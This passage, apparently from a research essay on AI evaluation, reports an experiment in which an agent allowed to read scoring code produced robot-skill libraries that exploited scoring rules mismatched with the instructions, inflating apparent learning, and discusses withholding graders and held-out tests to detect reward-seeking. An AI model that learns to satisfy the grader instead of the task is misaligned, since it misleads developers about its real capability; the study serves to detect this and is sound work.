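The difference mattered on 16 tasks whose scoring rules didn't match the robot's instructions. In one, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, but the instructions didn't mention this. Over five rounds, success on these tasks rose from 6% to 55% when the second agent could read the code, and from 6% to 31% when it couldn't. Anyone comparing the two learning curves would have thought the first system was learning about twice as fast.

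The researchers then tested the finished libraries on new arrangements of the same tasks, and judged every attempt by two sets of rules:

| What the second agent saw | Original rules | Rules rewritten to match the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| The scoring code as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

The lead disappeared under the rewritten rules, even though the robot's behaviour was identical. On nine other tasks, where the original rules already matched the instructions, reading the code gave no advantage (80.6% against 83.3%). On 200 attempts at ten unfamiliar tasks, the robot succeeded 65 times without a library, 71 times with the library from the agent that had read the code and 80 times with the library from the agent that had not. The gap between 71 and 80 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the code produced more general skills.

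Huang and colleagues wrote the new rules themselves, which leaves some room for bias, although they checked by hand every attempt whose result changed. Some of what the agent found in the code should also have been in the instructions. But the experiment is good evidence that a steep learning curve can come from learning how the scoring works. The table consists of final scores, which were distorted too, so hiding the scoring rules protects an ordinary benchmark just as much.

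Keeping results hidden has a drawback, because developers may want to use them to correct a model during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend for reward-seeking. But if developers kept making changes until the grader gap shrank, the gap would become a target, and a small gap might mean only that the model no longer showed the tendency on those particular tests. Developers could use one set of tests to guide training and have someone else run a second set, withholding the results until training ended. Kaggle already uses private test data this way for ordinary scores.
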